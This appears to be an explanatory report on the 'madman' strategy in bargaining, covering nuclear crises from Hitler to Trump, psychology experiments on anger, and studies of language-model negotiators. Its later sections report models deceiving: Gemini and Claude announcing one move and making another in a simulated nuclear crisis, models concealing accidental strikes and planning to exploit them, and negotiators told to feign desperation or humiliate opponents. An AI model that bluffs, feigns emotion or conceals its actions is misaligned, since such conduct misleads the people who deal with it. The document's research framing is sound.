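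McManus sorts perceived madness into four kinds, according to whether a leader seems mad about one issue or about everything, and whether he seems to pursue extreme aims consistently or to act on emotion. She examines one case of each. She expects consistent leaders to do better, because their opponents can be almost certain of a fight, whereas an emotional leader's opponents may gamble that he will calm down.

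| Perceived madness | Expected effect | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme aims on one issue | Helpful | Adolf Hitler and the Sudetenland, 1938 | Britain and France gave in |
| Emotional when provoked | Possibly helpful | Nikita Khrushchev and Berlin, from 1958 | The Western powers stayed in West Berlin |
| Extreme aims on everything | Harmful | Saddam Hussein and the George W. Bush administration | The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 |
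| Emotional at any time | Harmful | Muammar al-Qaddafi and the Reagan administration | The United States bombed Libya in 1986 |

Early in September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that key British officials believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims were limited to uniting ethnic Germans in one state, and so the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many Germans lived, might satisfy him. Germany proved them wrong in March 1939 by occupying the rest of the Czech lands, and within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland.

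As McManus acknowledges, one case of each kind can only show that the theory is plausible. The United States was also far stronger than Iraq or Libya, so it could fight leaders whom a weaker country might have had to appease.

### Berlin and the nuclear alert of 1969

A leader's promises matter only if the target has noticed his threat and believed it. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, find that displays of madness often fail because the target misses the threat or doesn't believe it.

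In 1958 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, threatened to end the Western powers' access to Berlin unless they agreed to a peace treaty with East Germany within six months. He also threatened nuclear war, sometimes while drunk. The British foreign secretary called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". Richard Nixon, then vice-president, met him in Moscow, watched him turn red and pound the table, and decided it was all for show. Khrushchev also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them until much later. He eventually backed down and agreed to a summit.

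Khrushchev tried again in 1961 with the new president, John F. Kennedy. Kennedy recalled that when he said a nuclear exchange would kill seventy million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev looked at him as if to say "So what?" The threats only made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built, but by the time it took place in late October, he had dropped his demand and walled off West Berlin.

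Khrushchev's rages, like the supplier's furious letter, were weak evidence of irrationality because a sane leader could produce them just as easily. The missiles were better evidence because moving them took effort, but they could not influence people who didn't know about them. Some Western officials thought he might be irrational, but their governments still did not give up West Berlin. A leader can seem erratic in general without seeming very likely to carry out a particular suicidal threat.

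In October 1969, President Nixon tried to seem mad so that the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam into a settlement. He told his adviser Henry Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control. In an operation called Giant Lance, 18 nuclear-armed bombers flew towards the Soviet Union and circled near its border for several days.

According to Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, Nixon kept the alert secret because he knew the American public and US allies would object. The alert therefore used forces whose movements few people would notice, and those forces had little to do with a possible attack on Vietnam. Soviet officials later said they had seen the activity but had no idea what it was for. Seitz and Talmadge add that the Soviets may have taken it as a warning about their border conflict with China.

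The act did make some impression. Sechser and Fuhrmann quote the Soviet ambassador's report to Moscow on Nixon's "growing emotionalism". But another Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions, and the Soviet position on Vietnam did not change. Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, is more favorable, saying that the alert seems to have reinforced Soviet caution even though it did not end the war. The alert was also dangerous, because the air force relaxed some of its peacetime safety rules and a bomber carrying nuclear weapons had a near-accident.

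Nixon's secrecy shows how allies get in the way of a madman strategy. They can veto the threat if the leader consults them, and they may try to restrain him if he doesn't. In 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons. Four days later the British prime minister arrived in Washington, and he left with a promise that the United States would consult Britain before using them.

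### Why the studies disagree

McManus has also tested the madman theory statistically, on a large sample of leaders. She found that a reputation for madness made other states more likely to challenge a leader, and rarely helped him once a crisis had begun. This contradicts Acharya and Grillo's model, in which such a reputation deters attack. The findings may differ because countries in the model are safe from a crazy defender as long as they leave it alone. Leaving a leader alone doesn't protect his neighbours if he might attack at any time, so they may confront him early.

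Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, reports more favourable results from five survey experiments. In such experiments, researchers randomly give people different versions of a scenario to see how the changed detail affects their answers. Schwartz found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. He describes this as clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier studies had found.

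In McManus's data, a leader's reputation for madness is hard to separate from everything else about him. Leaders whom others call mad often run isolated countries with many enemies, and would probably face more challenges whatever their reputation. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The surveys avoid the problem through random assignment, but their respondents are not heads of government and don't have to deal with the leader over the next ten years. The surveys are therefore better evidence about whether madness makes a threat more believable, and McManus's data are better evidence about how a reputation for madness affects a leader overall. Both findings could be right, because a leader could gain a little in one crisis and lose more over a career.

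The findings of case histories depend on which cases researchers pick. Seitz and Talmadge concentrate on Nixon, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein, Qaddafi and Donald Trump, and conclude that the tactic typically fails. McManus includes the Sudetenland crisis, where the tactic worked, at least for a time. Successes may be harder to find, because a threat that works immediately never becomes a famous crisis, and a leader who wins may be remembered as shrewd rather than mad.

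McManus cites research on the Berlin crisis by Seanon Wong, who found that anger can influence the outcome when a usually calm leader shows it. This fits the theory of evidence set out earlier, because an outburst from someone who rarely has one is harder to dismiss as a habit.

### Trump's use of the strategy

Trump has been unusually open about the tactic. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* recounts a 2017 conversation in which his trade representative planned to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions. Trump objected and told him to say to the Koreans instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

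The scholar James Boys makes a qualified case for seeming mad in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026). He credits Trump's use of it with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, new trade deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher defence spending by NATO allies. He points out that Trump has carried out many threats that other governments had assumed were bluffs, including tariffs on allies and the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. But Boys expects the approach to lose force as it becomes more predictable, and warns that an opponent who believes a threat might strike first. *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), the Center for the National Interest's summary of his book on the subject, similarly describes calculated irrationality as effective but enormously risky.

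Seitz and Talmadge are more critical. They accept that Trump won concessions from Britain but attribute them mainly to American economic strength. They argue that Canada couldn't easily have satisfied him even if it had wanted to. He justified tariffs on Canadian goods by citing defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, and he had already reopened a trade agreement he had negotiated himself. A Canadian government that gave way on one complaint had little assurance that he wouldn't raise another.

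Trump also retreated from some of his threats. Responsible Statecraft notes that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers in 2025, but that after a strongly negative reaction from the public and business, he paused his tariffs for 90 days before signing any deal. He then agreed to cut tariffs on China temporarily from 145 to 30 per cent without any specific, substantive concession in return. Some on Wall Street began to use the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". The article argues that domestic disapproval weakens a madman's leverage, because foreign governments doubt that he can keep up a costly policy.

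Latham argues that the tactic suited Nixon's time better. Information was scarce then, Soviet leaders were cautious, and a president who acted erratically stood out against an orderly government. Today people analyse and mock a threat within minutes, and Trump's reversals are no longer surprising. Latham thinks Trump's threats over Greenland strained NATO without producing compliance, but he still sees a use for limited ambiguity, such as the United States' refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan. The game theorist Sandeep Baliga is more sceptical. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, he argues that consistent behaviour deters better.

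Nobody can observe what a calmer president with the same economic power would have won, so the argument about Britain's concessions is unlikely to be settled. The record is more useful for forecasting. Boys thinks that many of the threats Trump carried out reflected views he had held for decades. On those issues he behaved like someone who meant his threats, and governments that assumed he was pretending were wrong. His clearest retreats came when markets fell or business complained. A government facing a new threat from him would do better to ask whether it concerns one of his old convictions and how soon it would hurt Americans than to ask whether he is mad.

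### What carries over to commercial bargaining

The poor record of nuclear threats is weak evidence of how often suppliers carry out theirs. Khrushchev was threatening a war that would have devastated his own country, but the supplier in the earlier example would lose only $30,000 by cancelling, which an angry or stubborn firm might well accept. An agent that used the nuclear record to estimate the chance of cancellation would refuse too often. However, a threat of nuclear war can work even when it is much less likely to be carried out than a threat to cancel an order, because the harm would be so much greater.

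An elected leader who feigns madness risks public disapproval. A supplier can threaten one customer in a private letter, and its other customers, its bank and its staff may never find out. Seitz and Talmadge argue that Nixon couldn't suddenly become a madman because he was already known as a shrewd politician. Pretending is even easier for a company with an AI agent, because it can have the agent write furious messages to one buyer and polite ones to the next, or start again under a new name. Feigned irrationality is therefore likely to be more common in commerce than in politics, and a negotiating agent should treat a counterpart's tone as weak evidence of irrationality unless it comes with a record that the counterpart can't easily discard.

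The largest difference is that companies can go to court. States struggle to make believable promises because nobody enforces them, but a supplier can sign a contract or provide a bank guarantee. The agent did better to refuse the owner who cancels orders on a whim, because paying him lowered the chance of cancellation only from 30 to 25 per cent. But the agent should pay if he provides a guarantee that gives the manufacturer $100,000 if he cancels after being paid. Giving in then costs only $10,000, while refusing costs $30,000 on average. If the supplier won't provide a guarantee, the agent should be less willing to believe that it won't make more demands.

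Enforceable promises therefore remove one of the main weaknesses of the madman strategy, and could make it more profitable in business than it has been between states. But courts also weaken the threat. If a manufacturer can recover part of its loss from a supplier that breaks a signed contract, it has less to fear from cancellation, and its break-even probability rises. In many legal systems, it can also ask a court to set aside a price increase it accepted under economic duress. These remedies are slow and uncertain, and of little use against a supplier that is bankrupt or abroad.

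Companies can also walk away more easily than states. The United States used force against Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein, but countries without that military power may have to live beside a reckless neighbour for decades. A manufacturer that concludes its supplier will never be satisfied can pay what it demands for the current shipment and buy from another supplier next time.

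## Do anger, desperation and stubbornness win concessions in ordinary negotiations?

A supplier negotiating a contract is more likely to get angry than to feign madness as Nixon did, and psychologists have run many experiments on how negotiators respond to anger. Anger often wins concessions from people who think it is real and have no one else to deal with, but it can backfire when they suspect it is faked. Language models also respond to shows of emotion, although most experiments on them used models that are now old.

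### Why real anger can make a threat credible

The supplier's letter might have come from a sales director angry enough to lose $30,000 just to hurt the manufacturer. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank explained why such a temper can be useful. Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises, and Frank developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court to get it back. A thief who expects him to consider only the money will steal the briefcase, but will leave it alone if he expects the man to be angry enough to go to court anyway.

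The sales director is in the same position. If revenge is worth $35,000 to him, he will cancel at a cost of $30,000, so he is a committed type while he is angry. But his anger has to last until the agent refuses, and the agent has to be able to tell it from acting. Frank thought people often can, because faces and voices are hard to control, though written messages give no such clues. If anyone could fake anger perfectly, pretenders would copy it until it meant nothing, as they did with the storage bill.

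### How people respond to anger

In *Emotion in social conflict*, Van Kleef (2004) describes some of the best-known experiments, which he ran with Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. In the first, 128 students each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract for up to 760 points. They thought the buyer was another student, but it was a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read what the buyer planned to offer next. Some also read angry remarks, such as "this offer makes me really angry", others read happy remarks, and a third group read only the plans.

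| Buyer's apparent emotion | Seller's average demand | Points conceded from first to sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| None | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

The students who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves and disliked the buyer, but they still conceded the most.

A second experiment, in which the program conceded slowly, moderately or quickly to 103 students, suggests why. When it conceded slowly, students gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one. When it conceded quickly, they gave up 208 and 166, a difference that could be due to chance. Students facing a slow buyer also thought that an angry one had a tougher limit than a happy one, and this belief accounted for part of the effect. They were treating anger as evidence of the buyer's limit, and they needed that evidence less when the offers were already good.

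In the same experiment, how quickly the program conceded made no significant difference to how fast the students lowered their demands. The slow buyer did best of all when it seemed angry and worst of all when it seemed happy. Stubbornness may therefore win little from people unless something else suggests that it will last. But the slow buyer still conceded a little in every round, so it was less stubborn than a committed player in a war of attrition.

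Van Kleef wanted the students to believe in the anger, so he told them that the buyer didn't know they could see its remarks. This greatly affects what the result means for the agent, because the students were like a buyer who finds a furious internal email at the supplier. Someone feigning anger has little reason to write such an email, so it is much better evidence of real anger than a furious letter addressed to the buyer. The students were probably right to give the remarks weight, even though in this case the remarks didn't help predict the program's next offer.

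Another problem, which Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out, is that the main studies of how anger affects agreements did not allow negotiators to end in deadlock, although real negotiations often do. Such studies can measure what anger gains from people who keep negotiating, but not how many people it drives away.

Anger wins less from people who have a good alternative, even if they don't take it. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, first asked people to respond to a written scenario, then had pairs negotiate face to face after advising one member of each pair to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, anger won larger concessions from people with poor alternatives. They conceded because the angry negotiator seemed tough, and toughness matters less to someone with another good option. An agent that can replace the parts elsewhere for an extra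 $8,000 has no reason to pay the supplier $10,000, even if the supplier's anger is real.

Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* describes research by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett in which some anger worked better than none for the person showing it, but too much caused problems. Showing anger can also damage a long-term relationship.

### When people suspect an act

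Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared surface acting, in which a negotiator shows anger without feeling it, with deep acting, in which the negotiator works up the feeling first. In a face-to-face experiment, people demanded more from a surface actor than from someone who showed no emotion, because they trusted the actor less. The second experiment used videos of a man who wanted to buy a car. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, viewers asked the surface actor for the highest price, the unemotional buyer for a lower one, and the buyer who really felt angry for the lowest, because they thought he was tough.

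This is less helpful to anyone facing a pretender than it seems, because deep acting is also a performance. The buyer in the video made himself angry for the negotiation, and it got him the best price. A sales director who works himself into a rage before a call and is calm again by lunchtime is also pretending. At most, then, people can detect whether someone feels angry, not whether he will carry out a threat.

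Deep acting may also explain why negotiators did well when Sinaceur and Tiedens advised them to show anger, although they too were acting on instructions. Some may have come to feel the anger they showed. The British Psychological Society's account of the study mentions earlier evidence that expressing an emotion can make people feel it. Sinaceur and Tiedens thought the tactic was best suited to short, one-off negotiations, because it might discourage people from negotiating with the same person again.

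Faking anger can also do harm after the deal. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which the tactic brought little immediate benefit and a large, lasting disadvantage. The target became angry in turn and trust fell on both sides, which puts the deal at risk when it has to be carried out. The paper calls this "blowback" and notes that faked anger had looked effective mainly in experiments where a computer program or an accomplice of the researchers conveyed it. Blowback is a deterrent to bluffers but also a danger to the manufacturer, because a purchasing manager who sees through the supplier's act may be furious enough to cancel an order that both firms need.

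In *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions*, Hideg and van Kleef (2017) found that faked anger lowered trust and raised demands only among people who score low on dialectical thinking, or comfort with apparent contradictions.

People also give ground to someone they can't predict. In experiments published in 2013 by Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues, negotiators conceded more to a counterpart whose emotions kept changing than to one who was angry throughout. They backed down because they felt they had lost control, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*. This is the unpredictability that Ellsberg described, and it worked better here than McManus's study of leaders would suggest. One reason may be that leaders seldom feel out of control, which Sechser and Fuhrmann found in nuclear crises. It is also unclear whether someone who only pretended to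 be unpredictable would gain anything.

### Begging and insults between language models

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a test platform in which language models trade resources, haggle over a price or divide $100. In one set of games, both players were GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the researchers told the second player either to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

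Feigned desperation raised the second player's payoff by about 20 per cent. In the game of dividing $100, a player who used insults got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, whereas a player without special instructions almost never got more than half. But some talks collapsed and left both sides with nothing, so the insulting player's average payoff was only about $49, much the same as without the insults.

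An average of $49 could come, for example, from the sender of the insults winning $70 in 70 per cent of games and both sides getting nothing in the rest. The target would then average $21, compared with about $50 from an even split. The insults would have cost the target $29 without gaining the sender anything. A pretender's tactic can therefore cost the principal a lot of money even when the pretender doesn't benefit.

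Real incompetence could be as effective as an act. In one game, GPT-4 offered an even split and the weaker GPT-3.5 replied with an exchange that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but by the end it had offered most of its own money, and GPT-3.5 accepted. In another, GPT-3.5 offered to give Claude 2.1 $30 in return for $10, and Claude 2.1 agreed although it had no money to give. Bianchi and colleagues warn that someone could make such errors deliberately to manipulate an agent. These are single games picked from the logs, so they don't show how often this would work. But an agent that expects a pretender to look angry or mad might not suspect one that looks confused.

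GPT-4 also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, even when that made no sense. Bianchi and colleagues tested a buyer to whom the object was worth about ten times what it had cost the seller. In 41 per cent of games, this buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. An agent that splits the difference rewards extreme demands, because it pays $5,000 when the supplier asks for $10,000 and $10,000 when the supplier asks for $20,000.

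Begging had less consistent effects in later experiments. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran 1,737 games between six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the seller's cost at 40 and the buyer's limit at 60. The table shows the average price for some of the personalities they assigned.

| Assigned personality | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
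|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |

Desperation helped buyers but not sellers, while hard bargaining helped both. Hard bargaining did not lead to more draws, a category that included failed talks, so these games don't show the large downside that insults had in NegotiationArena. However, competitive players in these games were told to push for a better price, while the cunning player in NegotiationArena was told to humiliate its opponent.

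One of the games shows how an act can succeed even after the target has recognised it. A seller instructed to exaggerate its neediness opened at 80, far above the buyer's limit. In its private reasoning, the buyer called the appeal a negotiation tactic and concluded that it should ignore it. By the last round the buyer had offered 48, which would already have given the seller a profit of 8. The seller begged for "just 2 more" and claimed that it would otherwise default on its loans. The buyer then reasoned that the seller's emotional state showed that 50 was the seller's true limit, and agreed to pay that price.

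Oesterheld and colleagues noticed a related weakness, which is that models tend to give in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an expensive listing in its directory. The researchers could replace the rumours with something he doesn't care about and compare the answers. A model that gives in equally often in both versions is responding to the form of the threat and ignoring the harm. A counterpart feigning irrationality wouldn't need to find something that would hurt such a model's principal. Oesterheld and colleagues published no figures for this, so their observation is a reason to test an agent for the weakness but doesn't show how common it is.

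### What happens when a model is told to be angry

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, August 2026) is the largest of these experiments and the hardest to interpret. Pairs of language models haggled over 350 products, with each buyer and seller told to show one of five emotions or none. The five models tested included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Sellers cut their prices most for angry buyers, about twice as much as for neutral ones. But angry buyers bought the product in only 0.39 per cent of negotiations, compared with 15 per cent for neutral buyers and 29 per cent for happy ones.

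The deal rates look low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was only 80 per cent of the seller's wholesale cost, so rejecting the deal was correct. Assuming the models kept to their limits, which they nearly always did, neutral buyers closed about 31 per cent of the possible deals, happy buyers 58 per cent and angry buyers less than 1 per cent. The gap between angry and neutral buyers therefore remains when the impossible deals are excluded. But even neutral buyers negotiated poorly, failing to buy in more than two thirds of the cases where their budget was above the retail price.

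Another problem is that Luca and colleagues list a single instruction for each emotion, apparently for both roles, and some of these instructions make sense only for a seller. Anger came with the advice to "resist aggressive discount requests", but buyers are the ones who ask for discounts. To check whether the advice mattered, they repeated the experiment with only the name of the emotion. Angry buyers again closed about 0.4 per cent of deals, so the odd wording did not cause the failures. They report only deal rates for this version, so the wording may still have affected the price cuts.

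Those price cuts are the weakest part of the evidence. Luca and colleagues measured them in dollars per round, for products that ranged from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. They also adjusted for price, but their figures imply that they divided every cut by the same average price, about $1.5 million. The result therefore mainly reflects negotiations over expensive property, and a seller who halved the price of a $20 product would barely affect it.

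Dividing by the number of rounds also favours angry buyers, whose talks lasted about 6 turns, compared with nearly 11 for neutral buyers. A crude correction, multiplying the average cut per round by the average number of turns, reduces the angry buyers' advantage from about 100 per cent to about 15 per cent. In any case, the cuts hardly benefited angry buyers, whose average discount on completed purchases was close to zero, compared with 10 per cent for happy buyers and 17 per cent for fearful ones.

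The results for angry sellers are closer to the manufacturer's problem. Neutral buyers bought from angry sellers 7.6 per cent of the time and from neutral sellers 16.4 per cent of the time. Across all buyers, angry sellers earned a markup of 18 per cent over wholesale cost on the products they sold, instead of 13. Because they sold less often, they made roughly a third less profit per negotiation despite the higher markup, if all products count equally. Insults had a similar effect in NegotiationArena, improving the terms for the angry side but making a deal less likely.

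In this experiment only the buyer could accept or reject a deal, and 87 per cent of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection. The instruction to show anger therefore changed the model's decisions as well as its tone. Suppose a supplier intends to ship whatever happens, but tells its AI negotiator to act furious and gives it the authority to cancel the order. The AI may cancel, because it hasn't been told that the anger is only for show. It would then behave like a committed type even though the supplier is only pretending. Rejecting a price is a much smaller step than cancelling at a loss of $30,000, so the 87 per cent figure is weak evidence of how likely this is. Even so, an agent facing such a supplier has good reason to ask who there can cancel the order.

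In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had Gemma3-12B, a small model, play two groups of vehicles that bargained over road space for up to five rounds. About 69 per cent of the 1,080 negotiations succeeded. In every failed negotiation, at least one side responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its demand, which happened in only 2.7 per cent of the successful ones. The link may not be causal, since raising a demand moves the sides apart almost by definition.

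Zhou and colleagues also had each model write a private note alongside its public message. The attitudes in the two matched less than half the time. For example, a model might be dismissive in private and polite in public. But the amounts it asked for in the note and the message were often identical. For these models, the amount in an offer was a better guide to what the counterpart wanted than the tone of the message.

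### When an agent understands its counterpart but doesn't use it

The buyer that recognised the begging and paid anyway is an example of a more general problem. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models benefit from knowing what the other side wants. Agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Scores ranged from 0, equivalent to walking away, to 1, the best possible contract.

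| Who had the list | Buyer's score when they agreed | Seller's score when they agreed | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

In talks that reached a deal, giving the seller the list helped the buyer. The seller's score dropped by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but the seller clearly gained nothing. If failed talks are included and count as zero, the informed seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56, so by this measure the list made the seller worse off without helping the buyer.

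In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably better price. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

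Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to demand before each offer. The requirement raised the share of failed talks from 13 to 20 per cent and brought the agreements no closer to the best available deals.

None of these negotiations involved a threat, but an agent with the same weakness could conclude that the supplier is probably bluffing and still offer it $10,000. Better judgement of who is pretending would then do little good on its own. A principal testing an agent should therefore check what the agent pays as well as what it concludes about the counterpart. Cosentino and colleagues suggest training models on the results of whole negotiations instead of the quality of single replies. Such training could include hostile sellers, to give the agent practice at acting on its own estimate.

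## What do AI agents do in simulated crises with unpredictable opponents?

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated international crises, where an opponent can threaten nuclear war. The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. One of the two leaders the models played had a reputation for unpredictability, and Gemini wrote in its private reasoning that its own unpredictability was partly an act.

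### How the games worked

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn had three steps. In the reflection step, the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and how far it could trust its opponent. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision step, it announced a move and then privately chose its real one, which could be different. Its 30 options were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could see what the other had announced and done over the previous five turns.

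The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, including announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the move with one up to three steps more extreme. The simulation told the model that this was an accident but showed its opponent only the resulting move.

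The wins in this table leave out the three games that models played against themselves.

| | Did what it had announced | Opponents rated it "not credible" | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 8% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 9% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

### Gemini's claim to be acting

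While playing the leader of a country called Beta, Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado" but that its decisions were calculated: "I know when I am performing for the cameras." Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns. Claude did so in 14 per cent, and GPT-5.2 almost never did.

Gemini's briefing had already supplied this description, though a pretender might well describe itself the same way. The briefing called Beta's leader unpredictable and dramatic, with a style of "bravado", but "ultimately calculating". A footnote shows that one of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from Claude playing Beta. Payne's answer to the concern that the briefing shaped the behavior is that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Gemini also reasoned this way as Alpha, whose leader had a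 cautious profile. After an accident, it planned to use its new "madman" image to hold on to territory. The briefing therefore probably explains some of Gemini's talk about acting, but not all of it.

Acting unpredictably brought Gemini no visible benefit. Opponents trusted it less than they trusted the other models, and it won only 4 of its 12 games against them. But a player with an even chance of winning each game would win four or fewer about 19 per cent of the time, so the games don't show that unpredictability hurt Gemini either.

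Claude deceived its opponents more selectively. At low stakes it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more dangerous moves. Payne thinks this worked better than Gemini's approach because opponents had learned to trust Claude.

These announcements may have differed from the supplier's letter because, according to one passage in Payne's appendix, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved. Another passage, however, describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn. If the first passage is right, a bluff couldn't frighten an opponent before it moved and could only build a reputation for later turns, so the games are better evidence about reputation than about how an agent responds to a first threat.

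### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, a pattern that Payne suspects came from training on human feedback. Its opponents believed these statements and escalated because they expected no strong response, and GPT-5.2 lost all four games.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these games, each side was warned in its briefing that the other was planning to overthrow its government. Shortly before the deadline, Gemini reasoned that all-out nuclear war would be "economic suicide" for GPT-5.2's country. It concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and expected a conventional attack. But GPT-5.2 was losing and had almost no time to recover, so it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into an all-out nuclear attack. An agent would be reasoning as Gemini did if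 it refused a supplier's demand because the supplier would lose $30,000 by cancelling.

Gemini's argument depended on its opponent still having something to lose. A supplier's past behaviour can mislead an agent in the same way. A supplier that has backed down in a dozen ordinary disputes may really cancel when it is close to bankruptcy, because another $30,000 loss matters little if it can't pay its debts.

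If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's results would differ this much in this direction only about 3 per cent of the time. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, and some of them encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes rather than the deadline, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two.

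### Good observations and bad forecasts

In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final warning, which another accident turned into an all-out attack that destroyed Gemini. Gemini was right to expect a threat, though it underestimated how extreme the threat would be. Payne instead presents the case as a failure to act on a danger that Gemini had seen.

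GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either game. An agent should include accidents like these when it estimates the chance of harm. They can also happen when a supplier lets a truck booking lapse to apply pressure. Suppose the agent is sure the supplier is bluffing, but the bluff has a 15 per cent chance of accidentally causing a cancellation. Refusing then costs $15,000 on average, so the agent should pay the $10,000 if that would remove the risk.

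GPT-5.2 made a different mistake when it attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to "poor self-calibration". Claude's private reasoning shows that it sometimes did this deliberately. Payne calls the mistake projection, because GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency. The mistake may not have hurt GPT-5.2's play, since both explanations predict that Claude will go further than it says.

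GPT-5.2's forecasts were a bigger problem. On Payne's scale, all-out conventional war scores 100 and a limited nuclear strike scores 450. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' moves by 43 points on average, while Claude overestimated them by 6 and Gemini by 55. GPT-5.2 wrote that it had not turned its awareness of uncertainty into better predictions. The sellers in the car negotiations similarly knew what buyers wanted but didn't profit from it.

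Accidents affected 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and some planned to exploit the confusion. Opponents generally took the moves as deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming intent was often reasonable. Claude went further than it had announced in most of its dangerous moves, far more often than accidents could explain. GPT-5.2 did so in only about 10 per cent of its moves, so a surprise from it was much more likely to be an accident.

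### Threats that failed and concessions nobody made

After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike or anything more severe, it de-escalated 18 per cent of the time, or 14 per cent according to an appendix table that counts 28 cases. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter article about the study, gives the 25 per cent figure for tactical strikes, but in the paper that figure also covers milder moves such as nuclear signalling.

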